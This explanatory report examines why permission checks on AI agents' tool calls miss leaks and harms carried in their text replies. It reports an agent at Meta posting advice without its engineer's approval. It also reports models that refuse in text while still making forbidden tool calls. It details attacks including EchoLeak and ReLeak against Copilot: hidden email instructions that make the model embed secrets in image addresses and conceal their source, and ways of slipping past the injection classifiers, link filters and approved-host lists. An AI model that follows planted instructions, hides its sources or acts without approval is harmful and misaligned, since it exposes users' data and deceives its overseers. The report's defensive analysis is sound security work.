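# Why permission checks on an AI agent's actions miss harms in its text output

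## What a permission check on tool calls sees and what it does not

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools. It requests an action, such as searching a database or sending an email, reads the result, and repeats this until it has an answer. To let agents answer customers, write software and handle office work, companies give them access to private records and to systems that move money or delete files. The usual safeguard is action gating, in which software outside the model checks each tool call before it runs and approves it, blocks it or asks a person.

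Agents also produce text that never becomes a tool call, such as answers to users, document summaries, messages to other agents, logs and saved notes. A reply can disclose one person's records to another, and a permission check that covers only tool calls will not stop it. The size of this gap depends on how the agent loop works and which parts of the model's output reach the check.

### The agent loop

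Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, documents the loop for developers who build agents with its software kit. The host program sends the model a prompt, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model responds with text, tool calls or both. If the response contains tool calls, the host program runs them, adds the results to the conversation and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call, and the text of that response is the final reply. In Anthropic's example, a request to fix failing tests takes four turns: the agent runs the tests, then reads two files, then edits one and reruns the tests, and finally reports in plain text that everything passes. GitHub documents the same stopping rule for its Copilot agent.

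A tool call is text in a fixed format. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that the model never runs a tool. It writes structured output that names a tool and its arguments, and an ordinary deterministic program, the interpreter, reads that output and makes the call. Everything the model writes is therefore either a structured request, which the interpreter passes to a tool, or plain text, which goes to a user's screen or wherever else the host program sends it. An action gate checks each structured request after the model writes it and before the tool runs.

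### Prompt injection

Operators put a check at that point because they cannot rely on the model to distinguish whose instructions it should follow. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, attributes this weakness to models receiving the operator's instructions and a stranger's web page in one sequence of text, where they cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack that inserts commands into a database query.

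According to the same essay, an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker then only needs to plant a request in that content to fetch the data and send it out, which security researchers call exfiltration. An agent that lacks any one of the three is not vulnerable to this attack, so checking for them is a quick way to test a design.

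The third part is easy to misjudge from a list of tools. Willison's examples of outside communication include loading an image and offering a link for a user to click. An agent's reply can do both if the application that displays it turns web addresses into images and links, so an agent with no email or web tool still has a way to send data out.

### Forms of action gating

The simplest permission check is a list of tools. A developer using Anthropic's kit can name tools that run without asking, name others that never run, and limit a permission to particular shell commands. Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a central version for companies in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts the traffic between agents and tools and tests every request against written policies. It denies any request that no policy allows.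 According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway also removes from the tool list any tools the policies would always deny, so the model is not shown them.

Rules on a tool call's arguments can stop an agent from refunding the wrong amount, which a list of allowed tools cannot do. One AWS sample policy allows a bulk discount only if the customer has platinum status and the order has at least 50 items, and it excludes limited-edition and seasonal products. The customer's status comes from a login token that the model cannot alter. The quantity and product type come from the model's request, so the policy treats them as claims to check.

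Other gates search the arguments for signs of attack. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, extract every piece of text from a call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and match it against 22 patterns for things such as database attacks and personal data. Their gate blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of about 8 milliseconds. They built the attacks from documented techniques, so the perfect score is weak evidence about new ones. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) instead compares each call with a plan of the task. It blocks a call if the tool is not in the plan or comes too early, and flags arguments outside the scope of the current step.

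Many agents ask a person for permission, and people tire of being asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session while the software swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user, but field evidence also suggests that user review is unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and attributes 105 of them partly to user review. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts too uninformative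 to judge, with some overlap.

Asking users for approval less often seems to help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists products that ask once about a whole plan, or only when an action would leave an isolated workspace. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single actions, so they apparently do read plans. However often a product asks, though, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out that approval protects only the effects that the prompt asks about.

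A second model can also review actions in place of the person. In the experiment with the paid testers, the classifier that now reviews Claude Code's actions blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It did a little worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the system removes everything else the agent wrote so that a persuasive but wrong explanation cannot sway the decision. This is a sensible way to judge actions, but it means that one of the most carefully tested permission checks in use does not examine the agent's prose.

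### The 2026 audit of three agent frameworks

A permission check can apply rules to a call's arguments only if someone has written those rules. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public source code of three widely used toolkits to see what they enforce by default. The toolkits were LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. The paper, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes two controls that developers often confuse: a capability gate, which determines which tools an agent has, and per-call authorization, which determines whether a particular call, with its specific values, may go ahead for a given user.

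All three toolkits had the first control and none had the second. In LangChain and LlamaIndex, the code looks up the tool the model named and runs it with the arguments the model supplied. Type checks reject malformed input but accept an attacker's account number if it is correctly formatted. The Stripe toolkit restricts which kinds of action an agent can take, and a restricted key limits the agent further. Within those limits, the toolkit's public code forwards whatever amount, customer and currency the model chooses. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine what Stripe's remote servers might add. He presents the findings as design defaults that leave the second control to the developer, and does not claim a specific vulnerability.

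In a small demonstration with a mock payment system, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and the default code carried it out. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same request through ScopeGate, a gate written for the study. ScopeGate checks the tool, the argument values, any sum of money and a safeguard against repeated execution, and denies any request that fails a check. It refused the change because the account was not on a list that the operator had drawn up beforehand, out of the model's reach. It also stopped all 48 prepared attempts at evasion, and all 29 unauthorized calls by an attacking model that had 40 tries and read the reasons for each refusal.

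Those tests cover one author's attacks and one attacking model, so they do not prove safety. They do show that checking values is practical and that leaving out the check matters. Mellafe Zuvic also states that ScopeGate does not constrain text that the agent returns to a user.

### The case for gating

A defender of action gating can accept that limit and still argue that the gate is in the right place. A model can delete a database or move money only through a tool, so a check on every tool call covers every such act. AWS bases its design on this point. Tool calls also have defined fields, which allow simpler checks than any that work on prose. For example, an email request has separate fields for the recipient and the body, so a program can compare the recipient with a list.

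A permission check on tool calls can also help prevent an agent's reply from leaking private data. If the reply has only one reader, and that person is entitled to see everything the model had in front of it when it wrote, the reply cannot leak anything. An operator can aim for that condition by checking the calls that read data and letting the agent fetch only what the current user may see. *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a privacy test for agents that work with services such as email, relies on a similar idea. It sorts tools into those that locate records, those that return their contents and those that transmit, and audits only the transmitting tools, on the assumption that only they can leak. That assumption is reasonable for an assistant that reads its owner's mail and answers its owner.

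There is also good evidence that checking text is no substitute for checking tool calls. In *Mind the GAP* (February 2026), Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, on improper requests in six regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. The models had mock tools that returned planted personal data. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the tool calls and the final reply separately over 17,420 runs, and found that all six models sometimes refused in text but made the forbidden call anyway. This happened in 219 runs even when the instructions stressed safety. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs.

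Some of these cases are less serious than they sound, because a model may have made the call, looked at the data and only then declined to pass it on. The scoring cannot distinguish that from a hollow refusal. All six models also now have successors. Still, the results show that a polite refusal is poor evidence of what an agent did with its tools.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested enforcement, with rules that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, but enforcement helped protect the text because the models could not repeat data they never received. The share of runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the reply fell for every model, by 6 to 31 percentage points under neutral instructions.

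The experiment does not address the opposite question of whether safe calls guarantee safe text. Its leak measure counts a reply only if the model made a forbidden call first. If the model made only permitted calls and then disclosed someone's data, the study's main measure would count the run as safe.

### A leak made of permitted calls

A bank's support agent, for example, has one tool, which looks up accounts, and answers customers in a chat window. Alice asks about a late fee. The agent looks up her account, which the permission check allows, and answers. The bank runs the agent in one long session, so the lookup result stays in the conversation. Later, Ben asks why a transfer from Alice has not arrived. The agent looks up Ben's account, which the check also allows, and finds no transfer. It tells Ben that Alice has only £40 in her account, so the payment probably failed.

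The gate's log now holds two lookups, each for the customer who was asking at the time. A stricter rule on arguments would not have helped, because the agent did not need to look up Alice's account again during Ben's chat. A rule that compares the account with the logged-in customer would have blocked that lookup, and AWS names that mistake as one its policies can prevent. Turning the chat reply into a tool call with a recipient and a body would not have been enough either. The recipient would correctly be Ben, and the body would contain a figure that looks like any other. An output filter that checks the finished text for patterns would have the same problem, because nothing in "£40" marks it as Alice's.

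*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the fault exactly, using nearly the same bank-balance example. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of source and destination. The paper counts an action as a leak if any source *s* of the data it sends and any destination *s′* form a pair outside R. Alice's balance may flow to Alice but not to Ben, so (Alice, Alice) is in R and (Alice, Ben) is not. A program can apply this rule only if it has a record of which sources went into a sentence, and a list of approved calls does not contain one. Systems that label data and carry the labels through the agent's work are meant to supply that record.

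Tests have found failures of this kind. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) lists disclosure across accounts among the errors of retail support agents, usually after the agent accepts a user's improper switch to another identity. It is harder to say how often this happens in shared systems, because most tests could not have detected it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) notes that common benchmarks clear the agent's context between tasks, which removes the data that might have leaked. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents with several users, found that none of the earlier benchmarks it compared measured leaks from one user to another.

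The agent had permission to read the balance, and the same sentence would have been harmless if Alice herself had heard it. It was a breach because someone else did. In the theory Nissenbaum (2004) sets out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its setting. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a doctor's surgery, where it is appropriate to discuss a patient's physical condition but not their salary. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) lists five parameters for each norm: the sender, the receiver, the person whom the information concerns, the type of information, and the condition under which it may be shared, such as consent. In the bank's case, only the receiver was wrong. The gate had approved a tool name and an account number, which do not identify who will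 later read the answer.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) concludes that an agent's permission to read something is not permission to pass it on. The agent may hold a postal address both when it requests a delivery and when it asks product support a question, but the address belongs only in the delivery request. This principle is hard to turn into a working check. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls contextual integrity a distant ideal, since laws do not always match the norms people live by and surveys of individual preferences miss the collective side of privacy. A bank can write down that balances go only to account holders, but an office assistant deals with many rules of that kind that are unwritten.

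### The channels outside the gate

A gate on tool calls can miss text that leaves the model through several channels, including the final reply. Display is another channel, because the application may act on the reply while showing it, for example by fetching an image from an address in the text. Agents that work in groups also send each other messages, which a gate may or may not inspect, depending on the design. In Claude Code, handing a task to a subordinate agent counts as an action and goes through the classifier. When the result comes back, the classifier reviews what the subordinate did but can only attach a warning, according to Anthropic.

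Text often enters logs and memory without any tool call. Anthropic's kit streams each of the model's messages to the host program and writes the session transcript to disk. When a conversation grows too long, the kit replaces the older part with a summary, and a resumed session restores the files the agent read and the analysis it made. If an agent saves a note with a file tool, the gate can inspect the call, but a rule about which folder the agent may write to does not determine who will read the note or in which later conversation it will appear.

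Computer scientists faced a closely related problem long before language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. Lampson assumed that access control worked, so the service could read only what the customer had allowed, but it might still pass that data to the program's owner. The confinement problem is how to constrain a program so that it can transmit information only to its caller. Lampson added that a leak is worse than a wrong answer in that it usually leaves no evidence.

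The paper lists the ways out that Lampson could think of, and most have a plain counterpart in an agent.

| Leak in Lampson's list | Counterpart in an agent system |
|---|---|
| The service remembers data and returns it on a later call | Saved memory, or a session that several users share |
| It writes to a permanent file that its owner can open | Transcripts, logs and notes |
| It writes to a temporary file and lets the owner read it | Working files that other agents or users can open |
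| It sends a message to another process | Messages between agents |
| It encodes data in the bill | Usage and cost figures that accompany the reply |
| It signals through file locks or the load on the machine | The timing and number of the agent's requests |

Lampson's service answers only the caller who owns the data, so its answer is never a leak. But the bank's agent answers Alice and Ben in turn, so an ordinary reply can also leak one person's data to the other.

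Lampson's remedies show how much a full solution would require. A confined program must keep no memory between calls, and it may call only programs that are trusted or also confined. The caller must also be able to determine what the program puts into its remaining outputs, as a customer can work out a bill in advance from a published price list. Lecture notes from Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 reply by Lipner, who thought that stored data and legitimate outputs such as the bill could be controlled easily, but that signals hidden in timing could not.

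That ranking does not hold for agents. Operators deliberately give them memory and let them call other agents, and a user cannot determine a reply in advance. Lampson estimated that suitably restricting a bill's format would limit the information it could carry to a few bits or tens of bits. A chat reply has no such restriction, and one paragraph of it can contain a customer's entire record.

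## A reply that leaked data when it was displayed: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software, answers employees' questions using their organisation's mail and files. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal that data by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything. The data leaked when the employee's browser displayed Copilot's answer to an unrelated question. Aim Labs called the attack EchoLeak, and the vulnerability is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

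Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Fortune (2025) called EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning one that needs no action by the victim. The flaw's severity score was 9.3 out of 10. Aim Labs had demonstrated a working attack on a product that thousands of businesses used, but there is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak to steal data. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, lists the flaw as unexploited and fully mitigated.

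### From an email to a network request

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats that the employee can open. It then adds the matching passages to the model's prompt alongside the question. The search covers the whole mailbox, including emails from strangers.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs exploited this. The attacker's email contained instructions and resembled guidance on several common office subjects, so that many different questions would retrieve it. Once a question did, the email's text was in the prompt alongside internal documents. The instructions were to choose the most sensitive item in the prompt, write it into a web address, and include the address in the answer as an image. The attacker did not need to know what information the organisation held,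 because the model chose what to leak.

The chat window then displayed the model's text as a formatted page. Browsers automatically request the images in a page, and each request contains the image's full address, which here included the private item. Whoever ran the server could read that item in the server's log, even if no image existed.

Copilot normally names the documents it used, but the email also told its reader never to mention the email, and the model complied. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, an analysis based on public reports, that the employee would have seen nothing more unusual than a broken image.

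### Who sent the data

Copilot searched material that the employee was allowed to read, then wrote the employee an answer. It never sent the data by a tool call. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attacker could not have told it to email the secret out. A permission check on tool calls would have approved the searches, and there were no other calls to check.

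Two other programs made the network requests after the model had finished writing. The employee's browser contacted a Microsoft Teams service that the page could load images from, and that service contacted the attacker's server.

The case also shows that a reply can be unsafe even if its only intended reader may see everything the model saw. In EchoLeak, the employee was entitled to see all of it, but displaying the reply sent part of it to someone else. An operator who relies on the reader's permissions to make replies safe therefore has to make sure that displaying them doesn't send data to anyone else.

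Official records classify this fault differently. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, files it under command injection, which emphasizes the hostile input. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, which Microsoft updated in February 2026, uses a category for output that a program fails to make safe before another component uses it. The second category is closer to how the data got out, because the answer corrupted by the injection did no damage until the browser acted on it.

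### Keeping outside email away from private files

Microsoft's first safeguard was a classifier that screened incoming text for prompt injection before it reached the model. Aim Labs got past it by phrasing the instructions as if they were for the email's recipient and never mentioning an AI. Office email often contains instructions to people, so blocking every such message would also block ordinary work messages. Ravia adds that developers would need good collections of real injections to train a better classifier, and these are scarce.

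Once the email got past the classifier, no rule stopped it from influencing what Copilot did with internal documents. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to an older security hole, where a program with few privileges uses a more privileged one to reach files it could not open itself. Here, the stranger who wrote the email had no access to the company's files but could reach them through Copilot, which had access.

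Reddy and Gujral propose two ways to separate the sources. One is to put tags around outside text and instruct the model to treat it as having no authority. This takes little work, but it relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. The other is a rule in the search software that would make Copilot answer from internal sources by default and use outside mail only when the user explicitly asked for it. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects.

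That is probably right, but such a rule would also block legitimate requests. A manager who asks whether a supplier's new delivery date fits the project plan needs the supplier's email and the internal plan in the same prompt. With an exception for that request, an attack hidden in the supplier's email could work again, but without one, Copilot cannot do a large part of what people buy it for.

### Removing links and images from the reply

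Copilot also had an output filter that removed from each reply, before the employee saw it, any links and images that pointed outside the organisation. The filter should have stopped EchoLeak.

The filter failed because it recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the simple set of marks for headings, links and images that the model uses in its replies. Markdown allows other ways, and the software that displayed the reply recognised those too. The filter therefore treated an address written in a less common form as plain text and let it through, and the display software turned it into a working image.

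Any filter that searches raw text for patterns can have this kind of mismatch with the program that later displays the text. A more reliable design has the display software parse the reply first, then checks the links and images it found. Another option, which Reddy and Gujral recommend, is to accept only a small set of formatting, with links only to approved domains, and discard everything else. Their permitted set still includes plain images, which may be why they expect this measure on its own to fail against images that load automatically. An assistant that never displayed images from its own replies would not have had the zero-click problem, but users would lose some useful pictures and charts.

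Microsoft seems to have fixed the flaw partly by filtering the input. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes embedded images and the less common form of link from outside content before the model reads it. Microsoft also reportedly added options that keep Copilot from using external communications in some settings. Removing addresses from incoming mail makes an attack harder, but an attacker can disguise an address or describe it in words and have the model assemble it, so the reply still needs its own check.

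### Restricting which hosts the browser may contact

The next barrier was the web page's content security policy, which lists the hosts from which the browser may load images, scripts and other material. The browser enforces this list whatever the page's text contains. When Aim Labs pointed an image at its own server, the browser refused to load it.

The list that Ravia reproduces has 29 distinct entries for images. Nearly all are Microsoft services, and several entries cover every subdomain of a site. Aim Labs searched them for a service that would forward a request to another server. The team first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The team then found a Teams service that forwarded requests without an invitation.

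So the policy worked as Microsoft had written it, and the data still got out. An approved name on the list can cover other people's content. The SharePoint entry, for example, covers every SharePoint customer's sites, including one that an attacker sets up. The name also doesn't show what the service behind it does with a request. The browser checked that the address began with an approved host, but it did not examine the rest, which contained both the secret and the place to send it. This resembles the missing check on argument values that Mellafe Zuvic found in agent toolkits.

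A short list of approved hosts that only serve fixed files would have stopped EchoLeak's automatic request. Keeping such a list is hard for a company with as many products as Microsoft, because someone has to know what every service on every approved host can do and check again whenever a team adds a feature.

### Fetching images through a proxy

An application can instead block the browser from contacting outside hosts and fetch images through its own proxy server. The outside server then does not receive the reader's IP address, and the operator can limit the size and type of the files it returns.

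None of this helps if the proxy fetches any address it receives. In EchoLeak, the address contained the private data, so the attacker received the data no matter which machine made the final request. The Teams service was in effect such a proxy, and it let through a request that would otherwise have been blocked.

Reddy and Gujral suggest a proxy that fetches an image only if its address has a valid cryptographic signature and has not expired. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and changing the address invalidates the signature. The model does not have the key, so the proxy will reject any address that the model makes up or adds data to.

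The design's security depends on when the application signs an address. For example, it could sign a product photo's address when it retrieves the photo from the company's own catalogue. If it signed every address in a finished reply, it would also sign the attacker's.

In a table of countermeasures, Reddy and Gujral expect a signed proxy or a strict content security policy to stop the zero-click leak. They expect tagging or separating the sources not to stop it, since neither prevents a browser from loading an address that is already in the reply. They ran no experiments, so these are predictions, but the reasoning is sound because the controls closest to the network request do not depend on how cleverly the attacker worded the email.

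### Two more leaks through Bing in 2026

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was on the list of approved image hosts that Aim Labs published in 2025. Researchers twice used Bing to get data out of Copilot in 2026.

The first attack was *SearchLeak*, which the security company Varonis disclosed on 15 June 2026. It began with a link to a real microsoft.com page. Clicking the link put the attacker's instructions into Copilot's enterprise search, which could then leak emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the attack exploited a race condition in the program that cleaned Copilot's replies before display, meaning that the result depended on whether the cleaning or the display finished first. TechRadar describes the last step as a way around the content security policy. The policy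 allowed the browser to contact Bing, whose servers could be made to contact the attacker.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical but scores it only 6.5, partly because the victim had to click. It lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited.

The second attack needed no click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, presents three new zero-click chains against Copilot. The team that found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, also found these chains. Each starts with an email that the victim never opens. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) explains that in the first chain, the browser loaded an image from Copilot's answer and Microsoft's servers passed the data on. EchoLeak sent data out the same way, but through Teams instead of Bing.

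The other two chains used newer Copilot features. In one, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document with a link containing private data, and Microsoft's background processing later followed the link. In tests, the data leaked between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document. The last chain used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in an isolated environment. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that this environment has no network traffic, but the researchers broke the isolation and sent data out directly.

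| Attack | What the victim did | What contacted the outside server | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot a question | A Teams service, after a request from the browser | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Clicked a microsoft.com link | Bing, after a request from the browser | By 4 June 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Asked Copilot a question | Bing, after a request from the browser | 15 November 2026 |
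| ReLeak, documents | Asked Copilot a question | Microsoft's background file processing | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Asked Copilot a question | Code that Copilot ran | 17 September 2026 |

A permission check is most likely to stop the code chain, because running code is an action and the check can inspect the program before it runs. A check could also inspect the request to save a document, but it would have to detect private data inside a link, and a different system made the network request later. No setting in the employee's browser would have affected either chain.

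Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes Cato's conclusion that "too little progress has been made". Cato has an interest in saying this because it sells protection against such attacks, but the record supports it. Microsoft's injection defences failed against all three attack chains, and a relay through an approved Microsoft host worked once in 2025 and twice in 2026. Microsoft fixed every reported flaw, and Cato knew of no victims, but the fixes evidently did not address the general problem that an approved host may forward whatever it receives.

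Finding the next vulnerability is also getting easier. According to Antipov, Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. A host list that was safe only because nobody had checked every service on it becomes less safe when attackers can automate the search.

### Links that a person follows

The first version of EchoLeak that Ravia describes required a click. Copilot's answer contained an ordinary-looking link with the private data in its address, and the data leaked if the employee clicked it. Aim Labs then switched to images because a browser loads them automatically. If a vendor blocks every automatic request, the attacker can go back to the link. Willison (2025), in a note that shares the title of Ravia's report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, writes that about a dozen earlier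 products had leaked data in this way.

The browser's list of image hosts does not help when a person clicks a link, because the list governs what the page loads and the click leaves the page. The application can remove links to unapproved domains, and Reddy and Gujral advise following any redirects first to see where a link ends. They also suggest asking the user before Copilot contacts an outside site. However, Anthropic's experiment with paid testers found that people are poor at answering such questions, and a prompt that shows only the site's name would omit the part of the address that contains the secret. A familiar name is also little reassurance, since SearchLeak's link led to a genuine Microsoft domain. The Hacker News (2026) notes that phishing detection tools were unlikely to flag it.

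Systems that label data can also prevent leaks through clickable links by treating every link in a reply as a public channel and keeping private data out of the URL. But they still have to let the user read the answer, and the user can copy it. An employee might ask Copilot to draft a note to a customer, miss an internal price that the model took from a confidential file, and paste the draft into an email. The draft contains no link or image, so the browser and the proxy have nothing to block.

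## Advice that an employee followed: the Meta incident of March 2026

In March 2026 a Meta employee followed technical advice from one of the company's AI agents. For about two hours afterwards, other staff could access company and user data they were not authorised to see. EchoLeak moved private data out through a reply, but as far as press accounts show, the Meta agent's reply contained no private data. The harm came from the employee acting on the agent's bad advice.

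The Information first reported the incident, using internal messages and an incident report. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, which draws on a report in The Verge, describes the advice as inaccurate and gives the length of the exposure as nearly two hours. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives it as over two hours.

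Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. It also said that "no user data was mishandled", and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reports Meta's assurance that the data did not leak outside the company. These statements are compatible with the high rating because they concern what people did with the data, not how much of it they could access.

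Meta also said in its defence that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response" and that a human could have given the same advice.

### The post and the advice

The first of those points is only partly right. Posting on a forum is an action that requires a tool call, so an approval step could have stopped it. The engineer could have read the answer before it was posted, tested it, or decided that a colleague's question deserved a human reply.

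The engineer might have missed the mistake even if the agent had asked for permission to post. People approve nearly all the permission prompts they get from coding agents, and this prompt would have been about whether to publish the answer, not whether it was correct. An engineer who turned to an agent to save time might well have skimmed the text and agreed.

The advice itself was a separate failure. If the employee with the question had asked the agent in a private chat, the agent could have given the same wrong answer as its final reply, and the employee could have followed it with the same result. There would have been no post to approve. Action gating would have checked only what the agent looked up before replying, and probably would have permitted all of it.

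The agent did not need permission to change who could reach the data, because the employee had it. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". Ravia compared EchoLeak to a program that borrows another program's privileges. That comparison also fits the Meta incident, although there the more privileged party was a person, and the cause was the agent's error rather than an attack.

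### Could a human have given the same advice?

Meta is right that engineers also give each other bad advice, and a company's systems have to withstand it. This supports safeguards that work regardless of who or what gives the advice. But it doesn't show that people treat advice from a machine as they would the same advice from a colleague.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that isolate this difference. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to move each person away from their starting view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many regarded an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in disputing it.

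Preferences about exercise are very different from server settings, and engineers may argue more about their own systems. But on a technical forum, people find mistakes by arguing back. Someone asks whether a command is safe on a live system, or what happens to existing permissions, and the adviser reconsiders. If people ask an agent fewer of those questions, they will catch fewer of its mistakes before acting on them.

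An agent can also produce a long, confident answer to any forum question in seconds, whereas a colleague who did not know the answer might have stayed silent.

### Summaries that an outsider has falsified

Nobody set out to deceive the Meta employee, but an attacker can cause the same kind of harm deliberately by planting false information in something an agent summarises.

Gibney tested this for the security company Forcepoint in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. He built a simple email summariser for Outlook, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and sent it two versions of an invoice email that looked almost identical on screen. One version also contained 472 characters of white text at size zero, with instructions to use a different amount and date and not to mention the instructions. Gibney set the criteria for success in advance and ran each version ten times.

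All ten summaries of the altered email gave the attacker's date and the attacker's figure of €46,200, more than five times the real amount. They left out the real deadline and the real contact's name, which all ten summaries of the clean email included. None mentioned conflicting information, so someone who read only the summary had no reason to doubt it.

Gibney points out that this was the easiest possible target, with one message, one small model, no defences, and a setting that minimises random variation. The perfect score therefore does not indicate how often the attack would work on a commercial product. In March 2026, however, *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reported that researchers at Permiso had used text in emails to make Microsoft Copilot's summaries include phishing-style alerts. Even employees who distrust strangers' emails may well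 trust an alert in the office assistant's own window.

Removing hidden text would defeat Gibney's first attack, but Forcepoint's follow-up attack did not need any. *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026) reports 60 runs under six conditions, in which a fake email thread with no hidden text and no commands to an AI could put false amounts and dates into summaries. A person who opened that email could look at the thread and ask whether it was genuine, but a summary can leave out the details that would prompt the question.

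Criminals have begun to send phishing emails meant to manipulate both people and AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found such emails. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026, with false invoices for about $88,000 sent mainly to financial controllers. The emails contained invented reply chains for the human reader and invisible instructions for any agent that read the message.

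If an accountant pays such an invoice after reading a false summary, the agent has made no payment and sent no message. Its only tool call may have been to open an email it was allowed to open.

### How far AI can move people's views

A summary can mislead a reader who doesn't question it, but persuasion has to work on someone who may disagree. The results of two large 2026 studies on how well AI persuades people seem at first to conflict.

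*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to world champion debaters, and the best could win up to £1,000.

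| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

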